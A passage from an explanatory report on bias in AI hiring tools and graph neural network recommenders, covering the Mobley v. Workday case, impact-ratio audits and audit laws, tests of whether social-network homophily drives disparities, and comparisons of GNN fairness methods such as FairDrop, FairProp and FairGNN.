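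Workday also tried to exclude from the case applicants assessed only by HiredScore, an AI product it acquired in 2024. HR Dive reports that Lin nonetheless ordered the company in 2025 to list the customers that had turned on AI features. In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. A July entry in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that the court refused to let Workday immediately appeal that point.

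On June 22, 2026, Lin held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly ran its tools from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Lin also kept a claim that the software can screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that the alleged proxies include medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

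Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools in its own hiring. Lin did not rule in either decision on whether the tools had discriminated. According to HR Dive, Workday replied that the claims are false and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes".

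#### Evidence the plaintiffs cannot see

Workday says it tests its tools rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them.

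Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce reports on the make-up of its workforce, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. Those reports may show what Workday knew about possible disparities, but data on a company's workforce is a poor substitute for data on everyone who applied to its customers.

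#### The dispute over a class action

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday filed its response on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings, one opposing class certification and the other asking Lin to break up the age collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters and managers at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job.

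That argument has some force, because people can correct a tool's disparity. At Jobindex, recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the recommender's ranking would have produced. But people can also pass the disparity on in full, for instance by rejecting everyone with a "low" rating. The plaintiffs argue that the software put older applicants at a disadvantage before anyone at the employer made a decision. In 2025, Lin accepted that whether it did so could be the same question for everyone in the collective, however much weight each employer gave to the ratings. Workday is now asking the court to judge that issue on the evidence gathered since.

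Workday says that two developers built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the great majority of the people who joined the age collective. If so, many of them may have no claim, even if the tools do discriminate. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data gathered for the case do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. That is a serious gap in the plaintiffs' evidence, but it does not show that older and younger applicants fared equally well.

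Workday's most direct factual argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. But applications usually fail with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. A tool could halve someone's chances, and most of that person's applications to both sets of employers would still end in rejection.

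Mobley's run of rejections is hard to interpret for a similar reason. An applicant with average odds would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, but someone with a 1% chance of success at each job would have a 37% chance, even without discrimination. To learn what the software did, researchers would need the success rates of older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, both at employers that use the tools and at employers that don't.

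Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, to decide whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group, not whether Workday's tools discriminated.

### Four mechanisms and their link to homophily

The table sorts the cases by how the disparity arose or may have arisen. It includes the earlier LinkedIn and Instagram studies because they provide the strongest evidence about network structure.

| Mechanism | Where it appears | Link to homophily |
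|---|---|---|
| Biased labels: the system learns from unequal past decisions | Reported at Amazon, suggested at Jobindex, alleged at Workday | Plausible, if same-group referrals helped shape past hiring |
| Proxies: other information reveals a person's group | Reported at Amazon, alleged at Workday | Plausible, if people with the same college or employer tend to belong to the same group |
| Optimisation for clicks: the system favours people likely to respond | Probable cause of the skew on Facebook | Plausible, if predictions draw on friends' behaviour |
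| Network structure: unequal connections lead to unequal visibility or help | LinkedIn connection requests, calculated recommendations on Instagram | Shown for visibility on Instagram; on LinkedIn, shown only that refusals leave Black profiles with fewer connections |

A single system can combine several mechanisms. Amazon's tool learned from a mostly male set of résumés, then used words such as "women's" to apply the patterns it found to new applicants. Removing those words left the pattern in the training data.

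The evidence for the first three mechanisms does not show where the data came from. Reuters did not report how many of Amazon's past applicants had come through referrals, and the Facebook auditors could not see whether friends' clicks affected delivery. Similar disparities could have arisen in both cases even if social ties had played no part.

The LinkedIn and Instagram studies of network structure show that people's ties can contribute to a disparity, but neither measured the recommendations of a hiring system. OKRA, the Dutch job recommender, used a GNN on recruitment data, but text-only models had similar regional gaps.

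## How to test whether the network causes the disparity

An auditor can show that a hiring system's outcomes differ between groups by counting how many people from each group it selects and rejects. Showing that the graph adds to the difference is harder, because the auditor must work out whom the same system would have selected if the graph had different edges. Current audit laws require at most the counts of people selected and rejected.

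### The impact ratio

Suppose a platform shortlists 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply for a job. The impact ratio divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

This ratio falls below the four-fifths guideline in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC (2024), which enforces employment discrimination law, generally regards a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the regulators' term for disparate impact.

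A ratio below 0.8 does not prove adverse impact, especially when the numbers are small. With ten applicants of each sex, the platform would have shortlisted three men and two women, and one more woman would bring the ratio to 1. With 100 of each, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 percentage points about 10% of the time, and with 1,000 of each it almost never would. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers, and a ratio above 0.8 can still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

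The ratio also depends on how many people the platform selects. In the earlier management example, men's scores average half a standard deviation higher than women's. The same scores can pass or fail the guideline:

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 |

A recommender ranks people without a natural cut-off, so an auditor who chooses the list length after seeing the results can often determine what the audit concludes.

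Even a reliable ratio of 0.67 does not make the system unlawful. Under the guidelines, an employer can justify a selection method by showing that it predicts job performance. If another method is about equally valid and has less adverse impact, the employer should use that one. Evidence good enough to justify a pass mark may not be good enough to justify ranking people by the same score, which matters for recommenders because they rank people.

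The agencies usually look at the whole hiring process first. If a tool shortlists women at 67% of men's rate but interviewers make up most of the difference, the agencies will normally not challenge the tool. Courts are stricter, since the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step. The guidelines do not apply to age or disability law, so the four-fifths figure has no official standing in the age claim against Workday.

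Its standing elsewhere is now in doubt. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing rules on adverse impact may apply to AI selection tools. But on June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the guidelines' main parts, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal disparate impact law, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so private plaintiffs could still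 sue.

### What audit laws require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires impact ratios for some hiring tools. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers that use an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Thrift (2026), in *The NYC Local Law 144 Bias Audit Just Got Real*, gives the notice period as ten business days. The audit reports ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool.

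For tools that produce scores, the city's method compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The auditor therefore doesn't choose the cut-off, but the method can miss a larger disparity near the top of the list. In the management example, the city's ratio would be 0.67, even though a cut-off that only the top 10% of men passed would give a ratio of 0.37. The law also leaves out much of what job platforms do. It covers people who have applied for a particular job, and city guidance excludes tools that search a CV database or invite people to apply.

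Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department has agreed to most of the 13 recommendations. The 17 potential violations concern compliance with the law, so they do not show how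 many tools had a disparity.

The EU AI Act treats tools for recruitment and candidate selection as high-risk. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* says this category also includes tools for promotion and dismissal. Providers of these tools will have to examine their training data for possible bias, keep technical records and allow for human oversight, but the Act sets no minimum impact ratio. These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment now in force has postponed them to December 2, 2027.

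Illinois and California have extended their discrimination laws to AI without requiring audits. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers there must also tell people when they use AI in hiring. California's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years and let courts consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. An employer in either state could still run the comparison described below.

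### Four versions of one model

To find out what the graph adds, engineers can train the same model on the same people four times and change only the edges.

- **No edges.** Each person's embedding depends only on that person's own profile.
- **Real edges.** The model uses the platform's actual graph.
- **Edges shuffled within groups.** If Ana is connected to Beth and Clara to Dana, the engineers connect Ana to Dana and Clara to Beth instead. They treat ties between women and men in the same way, swapping a man only for another man. Everyone keeps the same number of female and male neighbours, but the neighbours are otherwise random.
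- **Edges rewired to an even group mix.** Everyone keeps the same number of neighbours, but the engineers pick them at random from the whole population, so a woman's neighbours include no more women than a man's do.

None of the job platform studies described earlier ran this comparison. When LinkedIn tested LinkSAGE, it divided members only by how actively they were looking for work. The Dutch study compared OKRA with models that differed from it in much more than their edges.

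The management example, with a correlation of 0.1 between real neighbours' scores, shows what the results might look like. The platform uses people's own scores when the graph has no edges, and the average of their neighbours' scores when it does.

| Version | Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edges | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Real edges | 66% | 34% | 0.52 |
| Shuffled within groups | 77% | 23% | 0.29 |
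| Even group mix | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

An ordinary audit would report only the 0.52. The version without edges shows that most of the disparity was already in the profiles and that the graph made it worse. This comparison is the most useful single one for a regulator because it measures the total effect of adding the graph, although it does not explain that effect.

Shuffling makes the disparity larger in this example because it removes the correlation between neighbours' scores. The difference between 0.52 and 0.29 therefore comes from who is connected to whom within each group. On another platform, shuffling could make the disparity smaller, for instance if the best-connected men were also the highest scorers.

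The cleanest test of homophily compares the shuffled edges with the evenly mixed ones. People have the same number of random neighbours in both versions, so only the group mix can explain why the ratio rises from 0.29 to 1. But this measures the effect of homophily among random neighbours. The platform's real graph lowered the ratio by only 0.15, so it would be wrong to report that homophily had cut the platform's ratio by 0.71.

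The impact ratio also makes the even mix look better than it is. Random neighbours provide no information about a particular person, so the platform would in effect be choosing people at random. Engineers need to report each version's accuracy next to its impact ratio, because on the ratio alone the least useful model will look the fairest.

### When ties carry real information

Suppose many of the men on the platform know one another from a forklift course that taught a skill the job requires. Adding the edges would then favour men partly because it helps the model find trained drivers. Randomly rewiring the edges would remove both the disparity and the information about who is trained.

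A more careful rewiring would replace each neighbour only with someone of the other sex who has similar qualifications. The result then depends on what the engineers count as a qualification, and they cannot settle that with statistics. If they match neighbours on management scores, every average stays the same and so does the ratio of 0.52, which would suggest that the group mix has no effect. If they match on job title, they treat titles as legitimate information, even if employers used to promote only men to supervisor.

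It would help to measure an outcome that doesn't depend on employers' preferences, such as results in a licence exam or a blindly graded work test. Adding edges may improve a model's predictions of whom employers hired, but this could be because the edges reveal qualifications or because they reveal employers' past preferences. If the same edges also improve predictions of exam or test results, they probably carry information about ability. Performance reviews are a weaker check because they exist only for people who were hired, and a biased manager may have written them.

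Social networks still affect the version without edges through the profiles it uses. Ana's profile lists her job title and employer, and she may have gotten both through a referral. The comparison can therefore show what the platform's graph adds, but not the whole effect of divided job networks on hiring.

Engineers can retrain the model for each version of the graph, which lets it adapt to the new edges, or train it once on the real graph and swap the edges afterwards. Swapping tests the model the platform actually uses, but it also gives the model neighbourhoods unlike those it learned from, which alone can change the gap. Either way, they should repeat every version many times, because results can vary between runs. The parity gaps that Qian and colleagues report for the German credit data have a margin of 11.6 points for the GCN and 6.4 points for the MLP.

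The test must also use the same rule throughout for choosing which trained version to keep. Qian and colleagues propose keeping versions whose accuracy and two related scores are within 5% to 10% of the best, then picking the one with the smallest fairness gaps. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the rule would probably understate the disparity at a company that selects its models for accuracy alone.

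According to the Justice Department's opinion, plaintiffs in a disparate impact case must show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and must identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them. A version of the model without edges could provide evidence on both points if it selected more women and predicted job performance just as well.

### Missing data and hidden rankings

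Both the impact ratio and the shuffled graph require data on people's groups, which many platforms don't have. Estimating the missing data can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups of the same size have true selection rates of 30% and 20%, and a program that guesses people's group is wrong for 30% of the people in each. The apparent rates would be 27% and 23%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.85, above the guideline. Guessing sex from first names was much more accurate than this at Jobindex. Guessing ethnicity from names and postcodes is likely to be least accurate for people who live in mixed areas, who may also have the most ties outside their group. The errors would then be related to homophily, which the test is meant to measure.

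In the United States, the EEOC (2026) proposed on July 23 to end the requirement to file its EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, which give the make-up of workforces by sex and race. These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they offer a rough check on whom employers hire. The Uniform Guidelines also give employers a reason to keep records, because agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has no data and employs unusually few members of a group. Employers would lose that incentive if the guidelines were withdrawn. In Europe, by contrast, the amendment that delayed the AI Act's recruitment rules also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

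Only the platform can retrain its model or see everyone it passed over. Outside researchers could adapt the LinkedIn experiment by creating profiles that are identical except for their contacts or past applications. If the profiles received different job recommendations, the researchers would know that contacts or applications affect the recommendations, but not whether a GNN was responsible or how large the effect is for real members.

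### Applicants who affect one another's results

An ordinary A/B test that removes the edges for some candidates and not for others would give a misleading estimate of the graph's effect because candidates compete for the same places.

Suppose a recruiter normally contacts 24 of 100 men and 16 of 100 women. The platform ignores the edges when scoring a random half of the women, and the recruiter now contacts 12 of those 50 instead of 8. If the recruiter still contacts 40 people in total, the four extra places must come from the men and the other 50 women. If each group loses two, the recruiter contacts 6 of those other women. Comparing the two halves, 24% against 12%, makes it look as if removing the edges doubles a woman's chances, but the real increase for the first half was from 16% to 24%. The increase would probably be even smaller if the platform removed the edges for everyone, because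 women could no longer gain places from one another.

Randomising vacancies avoids the most serious part of this problem, because the platform can score all the candidates for one vacancy with the same version of the model. People who apply for several jobs still carry some of the effect from one vacancy to another. Randomising whole cities or occupations would reduce that effect but leave far fewer units to compare.

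Employers' settings also complicate the test, because employers choose their own filters and cut-offs, and Workday's customers decide which AI features to switch on. Suppose two employers using the same tool each have 100 applicants of each sex. The first selects 30 men and 18 women, and the second 20 men and 32 women. Together they select 25% of each sex, so an audit that pools their data would give a selection-rate ratio of 1, even though the first employer's ratio is 0.60 and the second's is 0.63, with men at a disadvantage. To isolate the graph's effect, the platform would need to rerun each vacancy with all four versions while keeping the employer's settings fixed.

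### What the benchmark graphs can show

Researchers without access to a platform usually test GNNs on public datasets, but some of these don't record social ties. The German credit, bail and credit card graphs connect people who have similar records, so comparing a GNN's results with and without the edges cannot show the effect of social ties.

This weakens some earlier claims about fairness methods. Many studies showed that their method reduced the disparity of an ordinary GNN on these three graphs. Qian and colleagues compared two such methods, FairGNN and NIFTY, with an MLP. On the bail data, the parity gap was 7.3 points for FairGNN, 5.0 for NIFTY and 0.8 for the MLP, which was also the most accurate. The MLP also had the smallest gap and the highest accuracy on the credit card data. The methods were partly reducing a disparity that the artificial edges had created, and leaving out the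 edges worked better. On the German data, however, both methods had smaller parity gaps than the MLP and were only slightly less accurate.

Qian and colleagues conclude that the edges in all six standard datasets lack meaningful information. Their results for the Pokec networks and the NBA players contradict this. In those datasets, the GCN was more accurate than the MLP, which ignores edges, so the edges must have added useful information.

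They also altered the three similarity graphs to make the edges more useful. In the German graph, they deleted 4,000 edges between customers of the same sex with different credit outcomes and added 2,500 between customers of the same sex with the same outcome.

| Data | Measure | No edges | Original edges | Altered edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Accuracy | 71.4% | 71.5% | 82.1% |
| German | Parity gap | 7.3 points | 36.7 points | 24.5 points |
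| Bail | Accuracy | 88.1% | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| Bail | Parity gap | 0.8 points | 7.4 points | 10.0 points |

The altered graphs are a harder test for fairness methods because dropping the edges now lowers accuracy. But Qian and colleagues used people's actual outcomes to decide which edges to add and delete, so the new edges partly reveal the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that real ties between borrowers or defendants would be as informative.

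A simulation in the same study comes closer to a causal test. It had 5,000 people in two groups, with group unrelated to outcome. An MLP had a parity gap of 1.8 points, while a GCN had a gap of 11.0 points and was 8 points more accurate. The edges caused the increase, but the groups differed in more than homophily. The published probabilities imply that people with the positive outcome averaged 15 connections in one group and about 11 in the other, while those with the negative outcome averaged about 11 and 17.5. Separating the effect of homophily from that of the number of connections would require a shuffled version of the network and an evenly mixed one.

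The new dataset most relevant to jobs contains 6,951 Twitter users who work in computer science or psychology. Its edges are real follows, and the task is to predict a person's field without gender bias. According to the published counts, 62% of the edges join people of the same gender, compared with about 50% under random mixing. Occupation, rather than homophily by gender, could explain much of this pattern, perhaps all of it, because 95% of the edges join people in the same field and the two fields have different proportions of men and women. If people followed others at random within their own field, 53% of the edges in one field and 63% in the other would still join people of the same gender. Rewiring the edges to an even gender mix across the whole network would also remove most of the information they carry about a person's field.

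## Methods for reducing the disparity and how well they work

If a platform's graph widens a disparity, engineers can edit the graph, change how the model combines neighbours' values, change the training objective, or reorder the model's ranked results. Researchers have tested most of these corrections on credit, court and social network data rather than hiring data. The best-documented correction at a job platform is LinkedIn's reordering of search results for recruiters.

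### Changing the graph

In the management example, each person has 25 neighbours, 20 of them of the same sex, and averaging raises the relative gap between men and women from 0.5 to 1.5. Suppose engineers replace five of each person's same-sex neighbours with people of the other sex. The relative gap is then

(2 × 15/25 − 1) × √25 × 0.5 = 0.5

This is the level without the graph. Deleting ties can achieve the same result, but it takes more of them.

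| Change for each person | Same-sex ties | Other ties | Relative gap | Men and women recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5 | 1.5 | 77% and 23% |
| Replace 5 same-sex ties | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 60% and 40% |
| Delete 11 same-sex ties | 9 | 5 | 0.53 | 61% and 39% |
| Delete 15 same-sex ties | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% and 50% |

Deleting 15 ties removes the gap but discards 60% of the connections. Replacing ties keeps the number of neighbours the same, but some of those neighbours are made up. If Ana's new neighbours have nothing in common with her, their scores add noise, and the ties she lost may have been to people who took the same training course. Fewer changes are needed when neighbours are similar. With a correlation of 0.1 between neighbours' scores, three replacements bring the relative gap back to about 0.5.

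*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) deletes edges at random during training, but more often within groups than between them. It keeps an edge between groups with probability ½ + δ and an edge within a group with probability ½ − δ. With δ = 0.3, Ana, who has 20 same-sex ties and five others, would keep about four of each. The method selects edges at random again in each round of training, so most edges still contribute at some point.

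*EDITS* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes both features and edges before training to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance that values would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it equals the gap between the means, so, like discrimination risk, it can shrink while the shortlists become less equal.

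Kariotakis and Konar recently reran FairDrop and EDITS. On Pubmed, a citation network, the average scores of same-group and cross-group pairs differed by 0.081 with APPNP, an ordinary GNN, 0.060 with FairDrop and 0.028 with EDITS. Both methods also predicted links slightly better than APPNP. But the two groups were papers with odd-numbered topics and papers with even-numbered topics, so the test is little evidence of how the methods would work on people. On a graph of 6,172 criminal defendants, the parity gap between racial groups was 19.1 points with EDITS, no better than the 18.4 points with APPNP.

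Current, He and colleagues (2022), in *FairEGM*, imitate changes to the graph without making them. One version adds a learned list of numbers to each person's embedding, as if the person had gained an artificial neighbour. Another restricts these lists so that people in effect share a few artificial neighbours, and a third learns a weight for every existing edge. Training combines the usual link prediction loss with a "link divergence" loss, which for each person is

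Σ (group's share of population) × ln[(group's share of population) / (group's share of the person's predicted scores)]

If women and men are equally numerous but the model gives women 80% of the total score for Ana's possible contacts, her divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. An even split would give zero. Current and colleagues report that their methods made recommendations several times fairer on four datasets, with little loss of accuracy.

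However, this loss includes everyone's scores on the platform, whereas Ana sees only the top few. Men could receive half the total score and still be missing from her first ten suggestions if women's scores vary more. The measure that Kariotakis and Konar use for link prediction has the same weakness. Current and colleagues also accept that balanced suggestions are not always desirable. A platform might reasonably help women in logistics find one another.

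Others doubt that editing the graph is the right approach. Subramonian and colleagues say it is unclear whether an edited graph still means what the original did. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Representation Learning in Social Networks*, argue that rewiring mostly helps a model generalise and does not address fairness directly.

### Changing message passing

FairProp, which Kariotakis and Konar published in October 2026, keeps every edge and corrects the values after each round of averaging:

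corrected value = value − mean of the person's group + mean of everyone

In the management example, men average 51.5 after one round and women 48.5, so FairProp lowers every man's value by 1.5 and raises every woman's by 1.5. Ana moves from 48.9 to 50.5 and Ben from 51.1 to 49.5, so the platform now recommends Ana instead of Ben. Most of each person's value still comes from the neighbours, so FairProp does not fix errors within a group.

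The table compares FairProp with APPNP, the GNN it modifies. Gaps are demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy, APPNP | Accuracy, FairProp | Gap, APPNP | Gap, FairProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card users | Age | 80.9% | 80.8% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Defendants | Race | 67.1% | 66.8% | 18.4 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | Sex | 67.6% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | Sex | 67.7% | 67.3% | 6.6 | 0.2 |

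These are the strongest results among the newest methods, although the comparison does not include a model without edges. The loss of accuracy was greater when the task was to predict a number for German credit customers. FairProp reduced the gap between the average predictions for men and women to zero, but raised the average error from 0.404 to 0.481. Allowing a small gap lowered the error to 0.448.

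Groups with the same average score can still be shortlisted at different rates. Suppose men have 25 neighbours and women have four, so that after averaging over neighbours, the standard deviation of scores is 2 for men and 5 for women. If both groups have a mean of 50, a cut-off of 54 would select 2% of men and 21% of women. Kariotakis and Konar therefore also tested a penalty on the spread within groups. In link prediction, a strong penalty removed the remaining disparity, but it pushed all the embeddings towards a single point, and accuracy collapsed.

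There are two arguments for correcting after every round instead of once at the end. The first is that a single correction moves everyone in a group by the same amount, while repeated corrections move people with many contacts in the other group less than people surrounded by their own. The second is that a single correction burdens the minority, because the smaller group has to move further. A group that makes up 10% of the population would cover 90% of the distance between the groups. This matters for predicted salaries, for example, but not for a ranking, which depends only on how far the groups move relative to each other.

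#### A correction that failed on real data

In 2022, Subramonian and colleagues added a similar shift to Feature Propagation and related ways of filling in missing data. If the groups' averages differ by more than a chosen limit, the method shifts the filled-in values until the difference equals that limit. In their job applicant network, a limit of zero would give the three disabled applicants about 5.4, 4.8 and 4.8 years of experience instead of 5, 4.33 and 4.33. The group's average would then be correct, but all three individual values would be wrong.

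On simulated networks, the correction made people's groups harder to identify. A linear model trained on the completed data guessed the group correctly 60% of the time, down from 81%, but the filled-in values were about 21% less accurate. On two real credit networks, the correction did not improve fairness overall, and on one of them it seemed to make a GCN less fair. One possible reason is that there was little unfairness to correct, at least in the German data. The researchers did not find out why the method failed, and they suggested studying how degrees, features and outcomes differ between the real groups.

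#### Filtering selected edges

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, from August 2026, describes a method that weakens only some same-group edges. It targets an edge within a group if the two people share a neighbour or at least one of them is a "hub". During training, it ignores each targeted edge with probability p and otherwise multiplies its weight by γ. The strongest setting tested, p = 0.3 and γ = 0.7, reduces the average weight of targeted edges to (1 − 0.3) × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original. If the method targeted all 20 of Ana's same-sex ties, their share of the total weight would fall from 80% to 66%.

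The method also adds the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities to the training loss as a penalty. To separate the effects of the filtering and the penalty, the researchers tested the method without the filtering, without the penalty, and with the same number of edges filtered at random. The table shows the resulting parity gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Plain GCN | Full method | Random edges filtered | No filtering | No penalty |
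|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA players | 9.5 | 2.3 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| German credit customers | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Credit card users | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Income | 14.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| Pokec-n | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The paper attributes the gains to filtering the right edges, but its results mostly contradict this. Filtering random edges worked at least as well in every dataset except the small NBA one. In three datasets, the gap was smaller with no filtering. The penalty produced most of the gains on the credit card and income data. The rule for choosing edges is also less selective than it sounds, because it counted anyone in roughly the best-connected half of the network as a "hub".

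The full method was more accurate than a plain GCN on all five datasets, including by almost 10 points on the NBA players. But the version without filtering was nearly as accurate, so the improvement did not come from the filtering. On the German data, the full method was 70.6% accurate. Since 70% of those customers are good credit risks, a model that approved everyone would be about as accurate and have no gap between groups.

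#### Popular and unpopular items

*Heterophily-Aware Fair Recommendation using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Gholinejad and Chehreghani, 2024) describes HetroFair, a method for helping unpopular items in a recommender. A GCN's normalised average weights neighbours by their degrees, which can let a vacancy with 1,000 applicants outrank a better match with ten. HetroFair reduces the influence of degree by adding the similarity between a node's embedding and its neighbour's to this calculation. It also weights features differently when it combines neighbours, since connected users and items may be alike in only some respects.

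Gholinejad and Chehreghani report that their method reduced popularity bias and improved accuracy on six datasets. A method like this could help a small employer's vacancy reach suitable people. It would reduce a disparity between women and men only if popularity bias was part of the cause.

### Changing training

FairGNN, from *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2021), trains a GNN against an adversary, a second model that tries to recover people's group from their embeddings. The GNN gets a better result when the adversary does worse:

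GNN's loss = prediction error − β × adversary's error

Suppose β is 1. One version of the GNN has a prediction error of 0.50, and the adversary identifies people's groups fairly well, with an error of 0.30. The loss is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. Another version has a prediction error of 0.60, but the adversary does no better than chance, which for two equal groups gives an error of 0.69. The loss is then 0.60 − 0.69 = −0.09, which is lower, so training moves the GNN towards the second version. FairGNN also estimates the group of anyone who has not disclosed it and penalises any correlation between that estimate and the GNN's predictions.

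Training two models against each other can be unstable, and FairGNN's results vary widely. In Kariotakis and Konar's tests on Pokec-z, its accuracy was only 53.9%, compared with 67.6% for APPNP, and its parity gap was almost the same. In the subgraph filtering paper, FairGNN's gap on the income data was only 2.7 points, but its accuracy was 45.6%, worse than guessing between two equally common outcomes. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* reports better results, with a smaller average gap and slightly higher accuracy than a plain GCN. Even when training works, it shows only that this particular adversary could not predict group membership from the embeddings.

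A much simpler method, reweighting, changes how much each training example counts:

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / (share of people with both)

In the earlier table, each group has 100 people, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B have the label "qualified". Each qualified person in group B gets a weight of (0.5 × 0.45) / 0.15 = 1.5, and each one in group A gets 0.75. Both groups then count as having 45 qualified people, so group membership no longer helps the model predict the label.

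#### Parity and merit

Reweighting treats the difference in labels as something to remove. What the labels measure determines whether that is right and which fairness goals make sense. Zhang and colleagues add penalties for both independence (demographic parity) and separation (equal rates across groups among people with the same label). They describe these goals as complementary, but a useful model usually cannot fully meet both.

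In the same table, let t be the share of qualified people the model recommends and f the share of unqualified people, with both the same in each group. Equal overall rates require

60t + 40f = 30t + 70f

which is true only if t = f. The model would have to recommend unqualified people as often as qualified ones. Equal opportunity is less demanding because it ignores people without the label. A model could recommend 80% of the qualified people in both groups and achieve parity by also recommending 24 people from group B who lack the label.

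Those 24 recommendations are useless to employers and candidates if the label is a licence the job requires, but if it reflects biased hiring, many of the 24 may be people who deserved a chance. Subramonian and colleagues similarly argue for preferring parity when the training data come from sexist hiring decisions.

Biased labels also distort the accuracy figures in these studies. Suppose 60 of the 100 people in each group can do the job, but only 30 of those in group B have the label. A perfect model would recommend all 120 and score 85%, because 30 of its correct recommendations would count as mistakes. A model that reproduced the employers' decisions would score 100%. Some of the accuracy that a correction appears to lose may therefore be agreement with past discrimination, but none of the standard datasets can be used to measure how much.

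### Corrections compared with leaving out the edges

A fair GNN is worth using only if it does better than a model that ignores the graph. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (June 2026) compares its own methods and more than a dozen others with such a model. Its spectral filter finds group-correlated patterns that fade slowly during message passing and makes them fade faster. The table gives averages over several standard datasets.

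| Method | Uses edges | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | Yes | 66.4% | 8.6 points |
| FairDrop | Yes | 68.3% | 9.1 points |
| FairGNN | Yes | 68.0% | 5.2 points |
| Undersampling (balances the data by leaving some out) | Yes | 66.8% | 3.7 points |
| Spectral filter, best version | Yes | 70.2% | 6.0 points |
| MLP | No | 67.4% | 8.5 points |
| Reweighting | No | 70.3% | 5.2 points |

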